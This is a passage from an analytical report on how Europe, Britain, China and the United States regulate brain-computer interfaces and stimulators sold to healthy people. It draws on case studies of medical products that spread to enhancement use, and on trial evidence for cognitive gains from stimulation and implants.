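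A company would still need a surgeon, and surgeons answer to hospitals, professional bodies and national law on bodily harm. These are real obstacles, but they don't include a review of the product. In Europe, an enhancement implant might not need medical approval at all, which may be a larger gap in oversight than medical approval letting enhancement in without scrutiny.

In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues ask the EU to distinguish therapeutic from enhancing techniques in its legislation. EU device law already does this based on the maker's stated purpose, but it has no rule for implants classed as enhancement.

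### The proposed revision and off-label use

In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Regulation, mainly to reduce costs and delays for manufacturers. Its *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would extend the rules to accessories for Annex XVI products, but it would not close the gap by itself, because the products would still come under the Regulation only once they have common specifications.

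The proposal would help with the doubtful cases. A manufacturer, a notified body or a national authority could ask an expert panel whether a product belongs in Annex XVI. A member state could then ask the Commission for a binding decision, and the Commission could also decide on its own initiative. For a stimulating implant, this would probably be quicker than waiting for a court case. In May 2026 the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the member states' governments. That month the industry association MedTech Europe urged them to act on it in *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026).

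Europe has no single rule on off-label use like the one that protects American doctors. The Regulation deals mainly with companies that make and sell devices, while national law governs medical practice. Germany, for example, requires clinics to use medical devices only for their intended purpose. Under the Regulation, a business that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. This might apply to a clinic that regularly offered healthy customers an implant certified for paralysis, though probably not to a surgeon who did it once. The revision would state expressly that a health professional may adapt a device for an individual patient without becoming its manufacturer, but only if the purpose stays the same.

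### Britain

Britain left the EU before Annex XVI took effect. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had already published *Guidance for products without an intended medical purpose (Annex XVI)* to prepare companies for the change, but the annex never became law in Great Britain. Northern Ireland still follows EU device rules, so the same headset can face much stricter requirements in Belfast than in London.

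The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises the British government, interviewed 66 people from industry, research and other fields for its report *Neurotechnology Regulation* (2022). The report found that no regulator or department explicitly oversaw non-medical uses. Some interviewees said that the difference between a medical and a non-medical product was often only a matter of wording, which makers could choose so as to avoid medical device law.

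The Council recommended that device law cover every product that alters brain activity or acts on other nerve tissue, such as the spinal cord, whether worn or implanted and whatever its stated purpose. This would cover implants much better than the European list does. It would also include ultrasound, because the Council was concerned with any device that delivers energy to nerve tissue. Wearables that only record would stay outside device law, under the general rules on consumer protection, product safety and privacy. The Council did not place recording implants for healthy people in either group, so implants like Neuralink's could again be left uncovered.

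The MHRA had proposed to regulate brain stimulators regardless of purpose, and the Council supported this. The main change to British device law since then took effect in June 2025 and requires manufacturers to monitor their products more closely once they are in use. This partly meets another of the Council's requests, that makers of long-term implants explain how they will look after the people who have them. But the 2025 rules are for medical devices and did not bring products sold for enhancement into device law.

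### China

China also classifies brain devices by purpose. Under guidance its regulator issued in June 2026, a product counts as a BCI medical device only if it aims to improve, restore, compensate for or replace an impaired function of the brain or spinal cord. Chen and colleagues list entertainment products among those that do not qualify. An implant that gave a healthy person faster control of a computer would not qualify either, because the person has no impairment. But China's general definition of a medical device is wider and includes products that regulate or support a physiological process. The regulator already treats cosmetic breast implants as medical devices, so it could probably claim authority over an enhancement implant too.

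Chinese policy is more open to enhancement than the device rules suggest. In February 2024 the Ministry of Science and Technology published national ethics guidelines for BCI research, which give priority to restoring lost functions. They also allow researchers to explore non-medical uses to some extent, such as regulating attention, sleep and memory, if supervision is strict and the benefit is clear. The guidelines do not govern sales, so no company could rely on them to market an implant. But they treat enhancement as a legitimate aim of research, while the European rules do not address whether it is one.

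In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies, led by the industry ministry, set a goal of faster adoption of BCI products in manufacturing, health care and consumer life by 2027. The state also funds BCI research as a national priority and gives a quicker review to medical devices that work on a principle new in China, if the applicant holds a Chinese patent on the core mechanism. Dhawan reports that these reviews took an average of 180 days in 2024, about half the usual time. All five BCI products that Chen and colleagues found on the Chinese market in June 2026 treat patients. Their survey of 134 registered trials left out studies of healthy volunteers, so it does not measure how much enhancement research is under way.

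Chinese doctors have less freedom with approved devices, such as the NEO implant that China approved in March, than with drugs. The law lets them prescribe a drug outside its official instructions if good evidence supports the use, no better treatment exists and the patient consents. For devices, rules in force since 2021 require hospitals and doctors to keep to the scope of use in the instructions. Under these rules, a surgeon in Shanghai may not implant NEO in a stroke patient as routine care, let alone in a healthy person, while a surgeon in New York could do either with an approved American implant. The Shanghai surgeon could set up a small research study at the hospital, typically with one to five participants. NEO has been on the market for less than a year, so it is too early to tell how strictly hospitals will follow the rule.

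### The four systems compared

The table covers products that companies openly sell for enhancement. Off-label use of a medical device is a separate matter in all four places.

| Place and product | Who reviews it | When | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: stimulation headset or implant | FDA | Before sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| EU: stimulation headset | Notified body | Before sale, with a transition period for older products | No risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk, and proof that it performs as claimed |
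| EU: implant | Probably no device reviewer | After sale, if a problem appears | General product safety |
| Great Britain: headset or implant | No dedicated regulator when the Council reported in 2022 | After sale, if a problem appears | General product safety |
| China: BCI for healthy users | Unclear for implants; no device reviewer for most headsets | Mostly after sale | General product quality and safety |

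The American entry describes the law, but practice is looser. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* says that non-medical devices in the United States are, for now, subject only to general laws such as consumer protection. The FDA's wellness policy explains why this is so for recording headsets, but not for stimulators that are too risky to qualify. The FDA's authority is also more certain over implants that stimulate, which plainly affect a function of the body, than over implants that only record. For those, the FDA would have to argue that giving a healthy person a new way to control a computer also affects a function of the body. It would probably succeed, but no company has yet forced it to try.

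## Medical products that spread to healthy users

No company has yet sold a brain implant to healthy people, so evidence on how medical technologies spread to them has to come from other products, including some drugs. These have reached healthy people in four ways: companies have sold the same technology as a wellness product, doctors have prescribed products off label, makers have asked regulators for wider indications, and users have built devices at home. Tournas and Johnson worry about off-label use, which requires an initial medical approval but no further review. Regulators do review requests for wider indications, and wellness products and home-made devices don't need medical approval.

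### A headache treatment sold for wellness

electroCore, a small New Jersey company, makes a handheld device that the user presses against the neck to stimulate the vagus nerve, which links the brain to the heart, lungs and gut. The company sells the technology under three names, according to electroCore's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. gammaCore is a prescription device that the FDA has cleared for migraine, cluster headache and two rarer headache disorders. Truvaga is for general wellbeing, and anyone can order it from the company's website or from retailers such as Best Buy. TAC-STIM is meant to improve the performance of soldiers. electroCore developed it with a US defence department programme and sells it to active-duty military and professional organisations.

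The sales figures below come from electroCore's annual results (2026) and its results for the second quarter of 2026 (*Form 8-K*, 2026).

| Sales in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription products, United States | 19.3 | 24.1 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| General wellness (mainly Truvaga) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| TAC-STIM | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
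| All sales, including other channels | 25.2 | 32.0 | 14.1 | 19.0 |

Wellness sales nearly doubled in 2025 and made up 17 per cent of the total, while TAC-STIM sales fell by 65 per cent. Growth has since slowed. In the second quarter of 2026, wellness brought in $1.3 million, 29 per cent more than a year earlier but less than the $1.6 million of the first quarter. TAC-STIM brought in $185,000, almost the same as a year earlier. electroCore says Truvaga sales fell because it advertised less when media prices rose. In the first quarter, each dollar of advertising had produced $2.37 in Truvaga sales, according to electroCore (2026).

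These figures give little support to the idea that healthy customers are the more lucrative market. In its annual report, electroCore puts the global wellness economy at about $6.8 trillion, but its own share was $5.5 million. The US Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 71 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025.

electroCore's wellness business may reach more new users than its medical business, even though it brings in less money. By the middle of 2026, about 16,400 veterans had received a gammaCore, roughly 1,400 more than three months earlier. electroCore does not publish the number of Truvaga buyers, but at an illustrative $400 per handset, second-quarter Truvaga sales would equal about 3,300 handsets, more than twice the number of veterans who received a gammaCore that quarter. Nobody knows how many Truvaga buyers are healthy, since a person with migraine could buy one to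 avoid asking a doctor for a gammaCore.

No authority reviewed what Truvaga does for the people who buy it. electroCore sells it and TAC-STIM under the FDA's wellness policy, which lets the company initially judge whether its products qualify. It warns investors that the products could face more regulation if they stopped qualifying. On the medical route, the FDA gave gammaCore breakthrough status for post-traumatic stress disorder in January 2022, but four years later the company was still considering how to win clearance for that use. One study of the device in people with the disorder had enrolled about 20 participants by May 2026. For Truvaga, electroCore is targeting the stress-management market, where it needs no clearance.

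It is less clear that medical approval made Truvaga possible. Under the wellness policy, electroCore could have launched it without making a headache treatment. The medical business did pay for much of the engineering, and clearance probably makes customers more willing to trust the brand. The FDA has also examined a closely related device for safety, which buyers of most wellness gadgets can't expect. Truvaga shows medical technology spreading to healthy users, but it is a poor example of approval making that spread legally possible.

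Truvaga, a stimulator held against the neck, went on sale in the United Kingdom in January 2026. British device law does not cover products without a medical purpose. The EU's stricter rules might not stop it either, because their list covers currents that penetrate the cranium, and Truvaga is probably outside it.

The military buys TAC-STIM for its own personnel, so a soldier whose unit has bought the handsets may find it harder to decline one than a shopper at Best Buy would. Air Force and Army special operations commands are still evaluating the device, and its sales of $0.4 million suggest that few units use it routinely.

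Another electroCore product, Quell, has moved in the opposite direction, from over-the-counter sale to prescription use. Quell is a stimulator worn on the calf, and in 2014 it was cleared for sale without a prescription to people with leg pain. In 2022 its then maker, NeuroMetrix, obtained authorisation for a prescription version to treat fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. electroCore bought NeuroMetrix in May 2025 and no longer sells the over-the-counter device, though it plans a new product for leg pain. Of the roughly $4.0 million in Quell sales since the purchase, $3.8 million came from fibromyalgia devices for veterans. Public funding for treatment can be as strong a reason for a company to sell medical products as consumer demand is to sell non-medical ones.

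### Modafinil

Modafinil is a drug that keeps people awake. The FDA approved it in 1998, under the brand name Provigil, for the sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, and in 2004 added sleep apnoea and shift-work sleep disorder. Healthy people also take it. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023), in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, describe how students, academics, surgeons, military pilots and managers increasingly use modafinil or the attention-deficit drug methylphenidate to cope with long hours and demanding work. They list side effects including anxiety, insomnia and raised blood pressure.

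They give no numbers, but prescription data exist. In *Trends in On-label and Off-label Modafinil Use in a Nationally Representative Sample*, Peñaloza, Sarkar and colleagues (2013) used US government surveys of visits to doctors' offices and hospital clinics to estimate that the number of patients prescribed modafinil rose from about 58,000 in 2002 to about 556,000 in 2009. Off-label use grew more than fifteenfold, while approved use grew less than threefold. Overall, 89 per cent of the patients had no diagnosis for which the FDA had approved the drug.

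That remarkable share shows how far prescribing can depart from a drug's approved use, but it is weak evidence of how many healthy people used the drug for enhancement. Many of the patients had depression or multiple sclerosis, and their doctors were presumably treating the tiredness that comes with those illnesses. A survey of doctors would also miss a student who bought tablets from a friend or a foreign website.

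Cephalon, which made Provigil, encouraged the spread. In September 2008 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $425 million over the promotion of three drugs for unapproved uses. Prosecutors alleged that between 2001 and 2006 Cephalon had promoted Provigil for tiredness, lack of energy and fatigue, which most healthy adults could complain of at some time. Provigil had sales of more than $800 million in 2007, so the settlement for all three drugs equaled roughly half a year's sales of Provigil alone, which a company might reasonably regard as a cost of doing business.

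Cephalon also applied to sell modafinil for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The FDA refused in 2006, after reviewers identified a possible case of a rare and life-threatening skin reaction in the trials. Adults had by then been taking the drug for about seven years. The trials in children raised a concern that had not stopped the earlier approvals, which is a good argument for testing a product in each new group. No authority similarly assessed the drug for healthy adults who wanted to work longer.

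Prohibiting the purchase may not be enough either. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini write that Chilean health law forbids obtaining such drugs for unapproved purposes, yet the practice is growing there. They criticise Chilean legislators for drafting a law on neurotechnology without stating whether it covers drugs. The criticism is fair because a pill is easier to obtain than any device. For the same reason, modafinil is a weak guide to implants, which people cannot share with friends.

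### Magnetic stimulation clinics

Transcranial magnetic stimulation is closer to a brain implant, because it needs expensive equipment and normally takes place in a clinic. A coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses, which cause small electric currents in the brain tissue beneath. The FDA cleared the first machine for depression in 2008 and later cleared others for obsessive-compulsive disorder and to help people quit smoking.

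Some clinics go well beyond these uses and advertise magnetic stimulation for autism, brain injury or ringing in the ears. A few offer it to healthy customers who want better concentration or performance. Clinics have a financial incentive to do this, because once they have bought the machine, an extra customer costs them little more than staff time, and insurers have no say when the customer pays. Most customers for unapproved uses probably have an illness, but nobody publishes a count, so the number of healthy ones is unknown.

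The manufacturers may not promote these uses, but the restrictions on manufacturers do not directly govern clinics' advertising, so a clinic can make claims about the machine that its maker could not. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, and state medical boards can act against false claims, but neither assesses a treatment before a clinic offers it. The doctor who decides whether a customer is suitable may also own the business that charges for the treatment.

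This is the nearest existing parallel to a private clinic that offered brain implants to healthy people, but it is imperfect. Magnetic stimulation involves no surgery, and a customer who dislikes it can stop. Its most serious known risk is a seizure, which is rare.

### Botulinum toxin and glucose monitors

Botulinum toxin weakens muscles by blocking the signals from nerves. The FDA approved it in December 1989 for crossed eyes and eyelid spasms. Jean Carruthers, an eye doctor in Vancouver, had noticed that patients treated for eyelid spasms also lost their frown lines, and in 1992 she and her husband Alastair, a dermatologist, published a study of this effect.

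Allergan, the maker of Botox, won US approval to sell it for frown lines in April 2002. Its two main trials included 537 people, of whom 405 received Botox and the rest a placebo. After 30 days, the investigators judged that frown lines were mild or absent in 80 per cent of the treated group and 3 per cent of the placebo group. The regulator reviewed the cosmetic use on good evidence, but only after it had become common. According to the American Society for Aesthetic Plastic Surgery, Americans had about 1.6 million Botox injections in 2001, the year before approval.

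This is the best-documented case of large-scale off-label use by healthy people, and it supports the worry about drift. It also shows why a company might still seek approval when doctors are already using its product. Approval allowed Allergan to advertise the cosmetic use to the public. If companies had been free to promote that use beforehand, Allergan would have had much less reason to pay for trials. Court rulings that loosen the limits on promotion, such as *Caronia*, could therefore weaken one of the few incentives companies have to seek approval for new uses.

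In 2009 the FDA required its strongest warning on botulinum products because the toxin can spread from the injection site and cause trouble with swallowing or breathing. The most serious reports mainly involved children with cerebral palsy, not cosmetic customers, who receive much smaller doses. Doctors had given the children large doses to relax stiff limbs, an off-label use at the time.

Continuous glucose monitors spread to healthy users in a similar way, but more quickly. A thin sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells and sends the readings to a phone or receiver. Doctors prescribed them mainly to people with diabetes who took insulin. Around 2020, companies such as Levels began arranging prescriptions through online doctors for healthy people who wanted to see how their meals affected their blood sugar.

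In March 2024 the FDA cleared the first continuous glucose monitor for sale without a prescription, Dexcom's Stelo. It is for adults who do not use insulin, including people without diabetes who want to understand how diet and exercise affect their blood sugar. Stelo does not warn of dangerously low blood sugar, so the FDA advised people who have trouble with low blood sugar not to use it. In June 2026 RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory professionals, reported the first over-the-counter monitor for children.

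Healthy users were thus getting monitors for about four years before the FDA cleared one for them, compared with about ten years or more for botulinum toxin. The agency checked that the readings were accurate and the sensor safe, but did not require proof that monitoring glucose improves healthy people's health. That is a sensible limit for a sensor whose main risk is skin irritation. Even after clearance, it is unclear how many buyers are healthy, because buyers are not asked about their health at the pharmacy.

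Both products suggest that off-label use and formal approval are often stages of the same process. Healthy people use a product first, and the resulting market gives the maker a reason to run trials. This order does limited damage with a wrinkle injection that wears off in a few months. Learning about a brain implant this way would be much worse, because its first healthy users could not wait for the effect to wear off.

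### Home-made brain stimulators

Transcranial direct current stimulation needs little more than a battery, two electrodes and a way to control the current. Lakhan (2025), in *The Evolution of Do-It-Yourself Brain Hacking*, dates the first wave of home use from the 2000s to the early 2010s. Enthusiasts built stimulators from 9-volt batteries, relying on a sparse scientific literature and one another's stories. They discussed side effects in online forums, but nobody collected the reports systematically. Companies then released ready-made devices, including a headset from Halo Neuroscience for athletes and learners.

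The home-made stimulators had no manufacturer to hold responsible, no prescribing doctor and no review. People began building them before the FDA had approved any device of this kind to treat a brain disorder. They took the idea from published research, so a stricter approval process for medical devices would not have stopped them. Regulators could do something about companies such as Halo, but they have little power over people who build their own devices.

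Lakhan gives no number of users. *Who Uses Direct-to-Consumer Brain Stimulation Products, and Why?* (Wexler, 2018) surveyed 339 people who had bought ready-made devices. Some wanted to improve their thinking, while others were treating themselves for conditions such as depression. The respondents were customers of a few companies who chose to answer, so the survey cannot establish how common the practice is, but it shows that the enhancement market includes patients. Some of them may have bought devices because they could not get or afford treatment.

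Lakhan mainly argues that technologies move in the opposite direction, from amateurs into medicine. He points to brain-training games, which came before EndeavorRx, a video game that the FDA authorised in 2020 for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and to mood diaries, which came before therapy apps. He works for Click Therapeutics, which develops such apps, so he has an interest in presenting them as the mature form of a popular movement. Still, stimulation headsets are a good example for him, since Flow Neuroscience, a Swedish company that sells a headset for depression, bought Halo in 2021.

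Lakhan wants doctors to guide patients who experiment on themselves rather than dismiss them. This is good advice, and it would also produce better information, because a doctor who hears about a burn or a change in mood can report it. But it would do little to protect healthy users, who may have no reason to see a doctor.

### Implants that stayed with patients

There appears to be no documented case of a surgeon giving a healthy person a cochlear implant or a deep brain stimulator as an enhancement. Both devices have been on sale for decades, and American doctors have been free to use them off label. Surgeons have placed more than a million cochlear implants, and by 2019 more than 160,000 people had received deep brain stimulation. If approval alone were enough to bring implants to healthy people, there should be many such cases by now.

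A cochlear implant would worsen the hearing of someone who hears well, because the device replaces natural hearing with a much coarser signal and the surgery often destroys what hearing remains.

Use of cochlear implants has nevertheless widened among people with hearing loss. The FDA first approved them for deaf adults, then for children, and in 2019 for people who are deaf in only one ear. In 2022 Medicare raised the maximum hearing score for coverage, so people with somewhat better hearing now qualify. These changes followed evidence and official decisions, but they also extended treatment to people with milder impairments. A similar shift could matter more for a memory implant.

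Deep brain stimulation is a stronger test because it might do something that healthy people want. *Memory Enhancement Induced by Hypothalamic/Fornix Deep Brain Stimulation* (Hamani, McAndrews and colleagues, 2008) describes a man of 50 who received the stimulation to treat severe obesity. When the researchers turned on the current, he vividly recalled a scene from decades earlier, and after some weeks of stimulation he did better on certain memory tests. They and others then tested the method in people with Alzheimer's disease instead of offering it to healthy people.

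*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man in Germany who had electrodes to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At higher settings he felt extremely happy, and he asked his doctors to leave the current a little higher than his treatment required, but they declined. Because he was already a patient with an approved type of device, no regulator would have had to agree, and the only check was his doctors' judgement. That check worked here, but this is one case that doctors chose to publish, and a doctor who had agreed would have had less reason to write about it.

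Healthy people have received implants in the nervous system at least twice, both times in experiments. In 2002 surgeons in Oxford placed 100 tiny electrodes in a nerve in the arm of Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003), in *The Application of Implant Technology for Cybernetic Systems*, report that he used the signals to control a wheelchair and an artificial hand, and that the implant stayed in for 96 days. He also received signals from an ultrasonic sensor, which gave him a rough sense of distance that people do not normally have. This was a modest enhancement, but it was part of a study and did not involve his brain.

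The other person was Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist and a pioneer of brain implants. According to a 2015 article in MIT Technology Review, he could no longer get the FDA's permission to put his electrodes in new patients, so in 2014 he travelled to Belize and paid a surgeon to implant them in his own healthy brain. He wanted recordings of speech for his research. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation, and surgeons in the United States removed most of the hardware some months later. Medical approval did not make his operation possible, since the device was not on sale.

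These two men had unusual motives and professional knowledge, and they are hardly the start of a market. But their cases show that a healthy person determined to get an implant can find a surgeon. One country's device law would not necessarily stop such a person.

The long record of restraint with deep brain stimulation is also limited evidence about BCIs. The procedure has no demonstrated benefit for healthy people and carries the risks of brain surgery. The record therefore shows that the freedom to use a device off-label does not lead to enhancement when the device has little to offer, but not what would happen with an implant that let healthy people control a computer faster than they could with a keyboard.

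### How often it happens

Well-known examples of drift are a poor guide to its frequency, because people remember products that spread and forget the others. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route alone, and most of them never spread to healthy users. A handful of famous cases would be consistent with drift in one product in twenty or one in a thousand. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list all the products authorised in some period and follow each of them.

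Four of the six cases, modafinil, magnetic stimulation, botulinum toxin and the early glucose monitors, depended on an earlier medical authorisation because doctors needed a product on the market to use off label. Truvaga and home-made stimulators did not depend on one, so they are not evidence that medical approval lets enhancement escape review.

Researchers have better measurements of off-label use in general. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a national survey of American doctors to study 160 drugs. It found that 21 per cent of the drugs' uses in 2001 were off label, and that 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support. The modafinil study later showed how far a single drug can depart from the average.

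Some of the best figures on off-label device use concern stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. *Clinical Outcomes and Stent Thrombosis Following Off-label Use of Drug-Eluting Stents* (Win, Caldera and colleagues, 2007) examined 3,323 patients who had received drug-coated stents at 42 American hospitals. The use was off label in 1,817 of them (55 per cent), for example because the artery was narrower than those in the approval trials or the patient had just had a heart attack. These patients had more complications in hospital and more clots in the stent during the following year than the others. Their disease was also more complex, so the study cannot show that off-label use caused the difference.

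A rate of 55 per cent for a permanent implant shows that surgery and high risk do not stop doctors from using a product outside its approved indication. All of those patients had heart disease, however, so the study supports the part of the argument about doctors' freedom but not the part about healthy people.

There seems to be no comparable study counting healthy people who have received a brain or nerve stimulator. For implants, researchers could try using hospital and insurance records, which list a diagnosis for each operation. They would easily find off-label treatment of epilepsy or depression, but a healthy person who paid cash would leave no insurance claim. Healthy users of wearables would be even harder to count, because electroCore reports its sales in dollars and shops do not record why customers want a stimulator.

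## Whether these devices improve healthy people

If a device made healthy people much sharper, many would try to get it, and a gap in oversight would affect a lot of people. Researchers have tested external stimulators on thousands of healthy volunteers, usually against a sham that looks and feels much the same but delivers little or no current. The average gains are small. There appears to be no comparable trial of a brain implant in healthy people, so evidence about implants has to come from patients.

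### Stimulation from outside the skull

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Participants did the same mental training with either a real or a sham current through the scalp. Afterwards the stimulated groups scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. That would be about three points on a test scored like an IQ test. A randomly chosen stimulated participant would score higher than a randomly chosen sham participant about 55 times in 100.

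The gain was statistically clear only on the tasks participants had practised. On other working-memory tasks it was smaller and could have been due to chance, although the trials could not establish that the two gains really differed. The unpractised tasks matter more to a buyer, who presumably wants to do better at work and not just at the training exercises.

Results for other abilities are similar. *Transcranial electrical stimulation for memory enhancement* also reports an average gain of 0.19, across 119 trials with 3,786 healthy adults. The gain lasted for hours but diminished after a day or more. For attention, *Effects of publicly available non-invasive brain stimulation on attentional functions* reports a gain of 0.24 across 58 trials. *Effects of Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation On Cognitive Functions in Healthy Adults* (2026) reports no significant benefit from randomly varying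 current. Magnetic stimulation does no better on average. In 53 studies with about 1,500 healthy people, repeated pulses improved accuracy by 0.12 and reaction time by 0.13. Pulses aimed at the brain's memory network may improve memory of events more, according to *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory*, but that analysis combines healthy people with patients who have memory problems.

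The true effects are probably smaller still, because journals are more likely to publish trials that find a benefit. The reviews of memory and attention both found signs of this bias. For one form of alternating current, an apparent gain of 0.4 in working memory was no longer significant after correction for the bias. Researchers can guard against it by registering their methods and hypotheses in advance, but Scientific American reported that they had not done this for 98 of 102 studies of alternating current.

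Enthusiasts can fairly reply that few of these experiments tried to produce a large benefit. Antal and colleagues make this point and add that a serious attempt would adjust the dose systematically. But they also describe harms that are easy to miss. In one experiment, magnetic pulses made people better at detecting objects on one side of their visual field and worse on the other. In another, electrical stimulation during six days of training helped people learn a number task, but stimulation at a different site made their performance less automatic. Most studies use only one or two tests and would miss such a trade-off.

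### Vagus nerve stimulation after a sleepless night

The US Air Force has reported more striking results from stimulating the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck. McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2021), in *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance*, kept 40 people awake for 34 hours. In the early evening, half used a handheld stimulator developed for headaches and half used a sham device. By seven the next morning, scores on a multitasking test had fallen 5 per cent from the previous afternoon in the stimulated group and 15 per cent in the sham group. The stimulated group also did better overall on a reaction test repeated until 19 hours after stimulation. Stimulation had no effect on working memory or on a half-hour test of watchfulness.

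A Dutch team could not reproduce the benefit the Air Force had found. Bottenheft, Fonken and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, tested electroCore's gammaCore against a sham device in 34 soldiers from special forces and their support units. Stimulation made no difference to multitasking, reaction times, self-control or simulated close combat during a night without sleep, and the stimulated soldiers felt sleepier than those given the sham. They had received a shorter but stronger dose than the Air Force volunteers, which may explain the different result. The trial could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the Air Force's.

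In *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance*, Passi, Närväinen and colleagues (2026) stimulated a branch of the vagus nerve at the ear in 48 Finnish conscripts, half of whom received a sham. After a night awake, reactions at five and seven in the morning had slowed less in those who received stronger currents. The effect was small, and they found no effect on the ability to hold back a response. In the Dutch trial, stronger currents were associated with slightly worse multitasking, so the right dose is still unclear.

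Stimulation that leaves a soldier less tired at dawn gives him a real advantage, but it only preserves more of his usual ability. Passi and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether stimulation helps rested people. The best evidence that it does is an earlier Air Force trial of people who had slept normally. After stimulation on four consecutive days, their accuracy on the reaction test was still higher 90 days later. This result would be remarkable if an independent group could repeat it.

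*Sorting the mind* (Liu and Li, 2026) pooled 30 studies of ear stimulation in healthy people and patients and found an average cognitive gain of 0.41, but only 0.19 for working memory and attention. An earlier analysis of healthy people alone found a gain of 0.21. Journals have since retracted some of the studies in earlier analyses, so even the 0.21 figure is uncertain.

### Memory experiments with electrodes in the brain

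Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy for a week or two to find where the seizures begin. Some of these patients volunteer for memory experiments during that time. In *Memory Enhancement and Deep-Brain Stimulation of the Entorhinal Area* (Suthana, Haneef and colleagues, 2012), seven patients learned their way around a virtual town. They later took shorter routes to places they had learned during stimulation near the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, than to places they had learned without stimulation.

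A larger study found the opposite. *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (Jacobs, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports that stimulation worsened memory for both places and words in 49 patients. In *Closed-Loop Stimulation of Temporal Cortex Rescues Functional Networks and Improves Memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018), software learned to recognise when a patient was about to fail to store a word and stimulated the brain only then. The 25 patients recalled about 15 per cent more words. The timing and strength of stimulation probably both matter. Bottenheft and colleagues cite studies of epilepsy patients with implanted vagus nerve stimulators in which moderate currents helped recall and stronger ones seemed to harm it.

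None of this shows that an implant would improve a healthy person's memory. Epilepsy and the drugs that control it often impair memory, so some of the gain may be repair. A healthy brain may also have fewer lapses to prevent. Doctors choose the electrode sites to find seizures, as *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech implants, points out. The sites therefore vary from patient to patient and may not be the best ones for memory. Remembering a list of words for a few minutes in hospital is also very different from remembering more of one's life.

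A bigger problem is that researchers compare each patient's memory with the current on and with it off, but the electrodes are in place both times. If the operation had slightly damaged the patient's memory, this comparison would not detect it. A healthy buyer would need to know whether memory with the implant was better than memory before surgery, which these experiments were not designed to test.

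### Implant users compared with able-bodied people

Implants that only record brain activity have produced much better results. Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, using a game in which the user clicks on one lit square after another in a grid. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a correct click in a grid of N squares is worth about log₂ N bits. A wrong click cancels a correct one. In a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so ten bits per second is roughly one correct click every second.

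Able-bodied people typically reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays Neuralink's figures. Several of the 21 people with the implant in January had exceeded that range, and one had passed 10 bits per second within his first week. This is impressive for people who cannot move a mouse, but the comparison is between the best implant users and typical mouse users, and a skilled mouse user might still be much faster.

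Implant users still produce text much more slowly than keyboard users. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* describes a 2026 result from BrainGate, a US academic research programme, in which two paralysed people attempted the finger movements of typing. The faster typed 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words, and the other, who has ALS, typed 47. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), about 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 52 words a minute on ordinary keyboards.

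Speech implants are faster because they decode attempts to speak. One reached 62 words a minute in 2023, but it got 24 per cent of words wrong, according to Live in the Future. A man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years averaged about 56 words a minute with far fewer errors. Khajehnejad and colleagues say decoding rates approach natural speech only under constrained conditions, and stress that very few people have taken part.

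| Task | Best or typical result with an implant | Able-bodied people |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing and clicking | More than 10 bits per second | 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse |
| Typing | 22 words a minute | About 52 words a minute |
| Speaking | 56 to 78 words a minute | About 150 words a minute in conversation |

Paradromics reports a much higher figure for its Connexus implant, more than 200 bits per second, but it measured this in sheep, according to Live in the Future. The figure therefore shows how much information the implant can carry, and a person may not be able to produce intentions that fast. The same website says 200 bits per second is five times the rate of human speech, which would put speech at about 40. Rates for speech and for cursor control are not quite comparable, but by this estimate a healthy person talking to a computer already sends information about four times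 as fast as the best implant users do with a cursor. That weakens Musk's reason for giving healthy people implants, at least for now.

### The forecast about professional gamers

In August 2024, Musk said Neuralink was "pretty confident" that someone with its implant would outperform a professional gamer within a year or two, and he expected the implant to give faster reactions (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). The two years ended in August 2026, and there appears to be no public record of an implant user beating a professional.

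Some implant users play demanding games. Neuralink's second participant, Alex, played the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, and TechSpot reported that within hours of first connecting his implant, he beat the cursor scores he had achieved with other assistive technology. That is a big improvement for Alex, but beating a professional player would be much harder.

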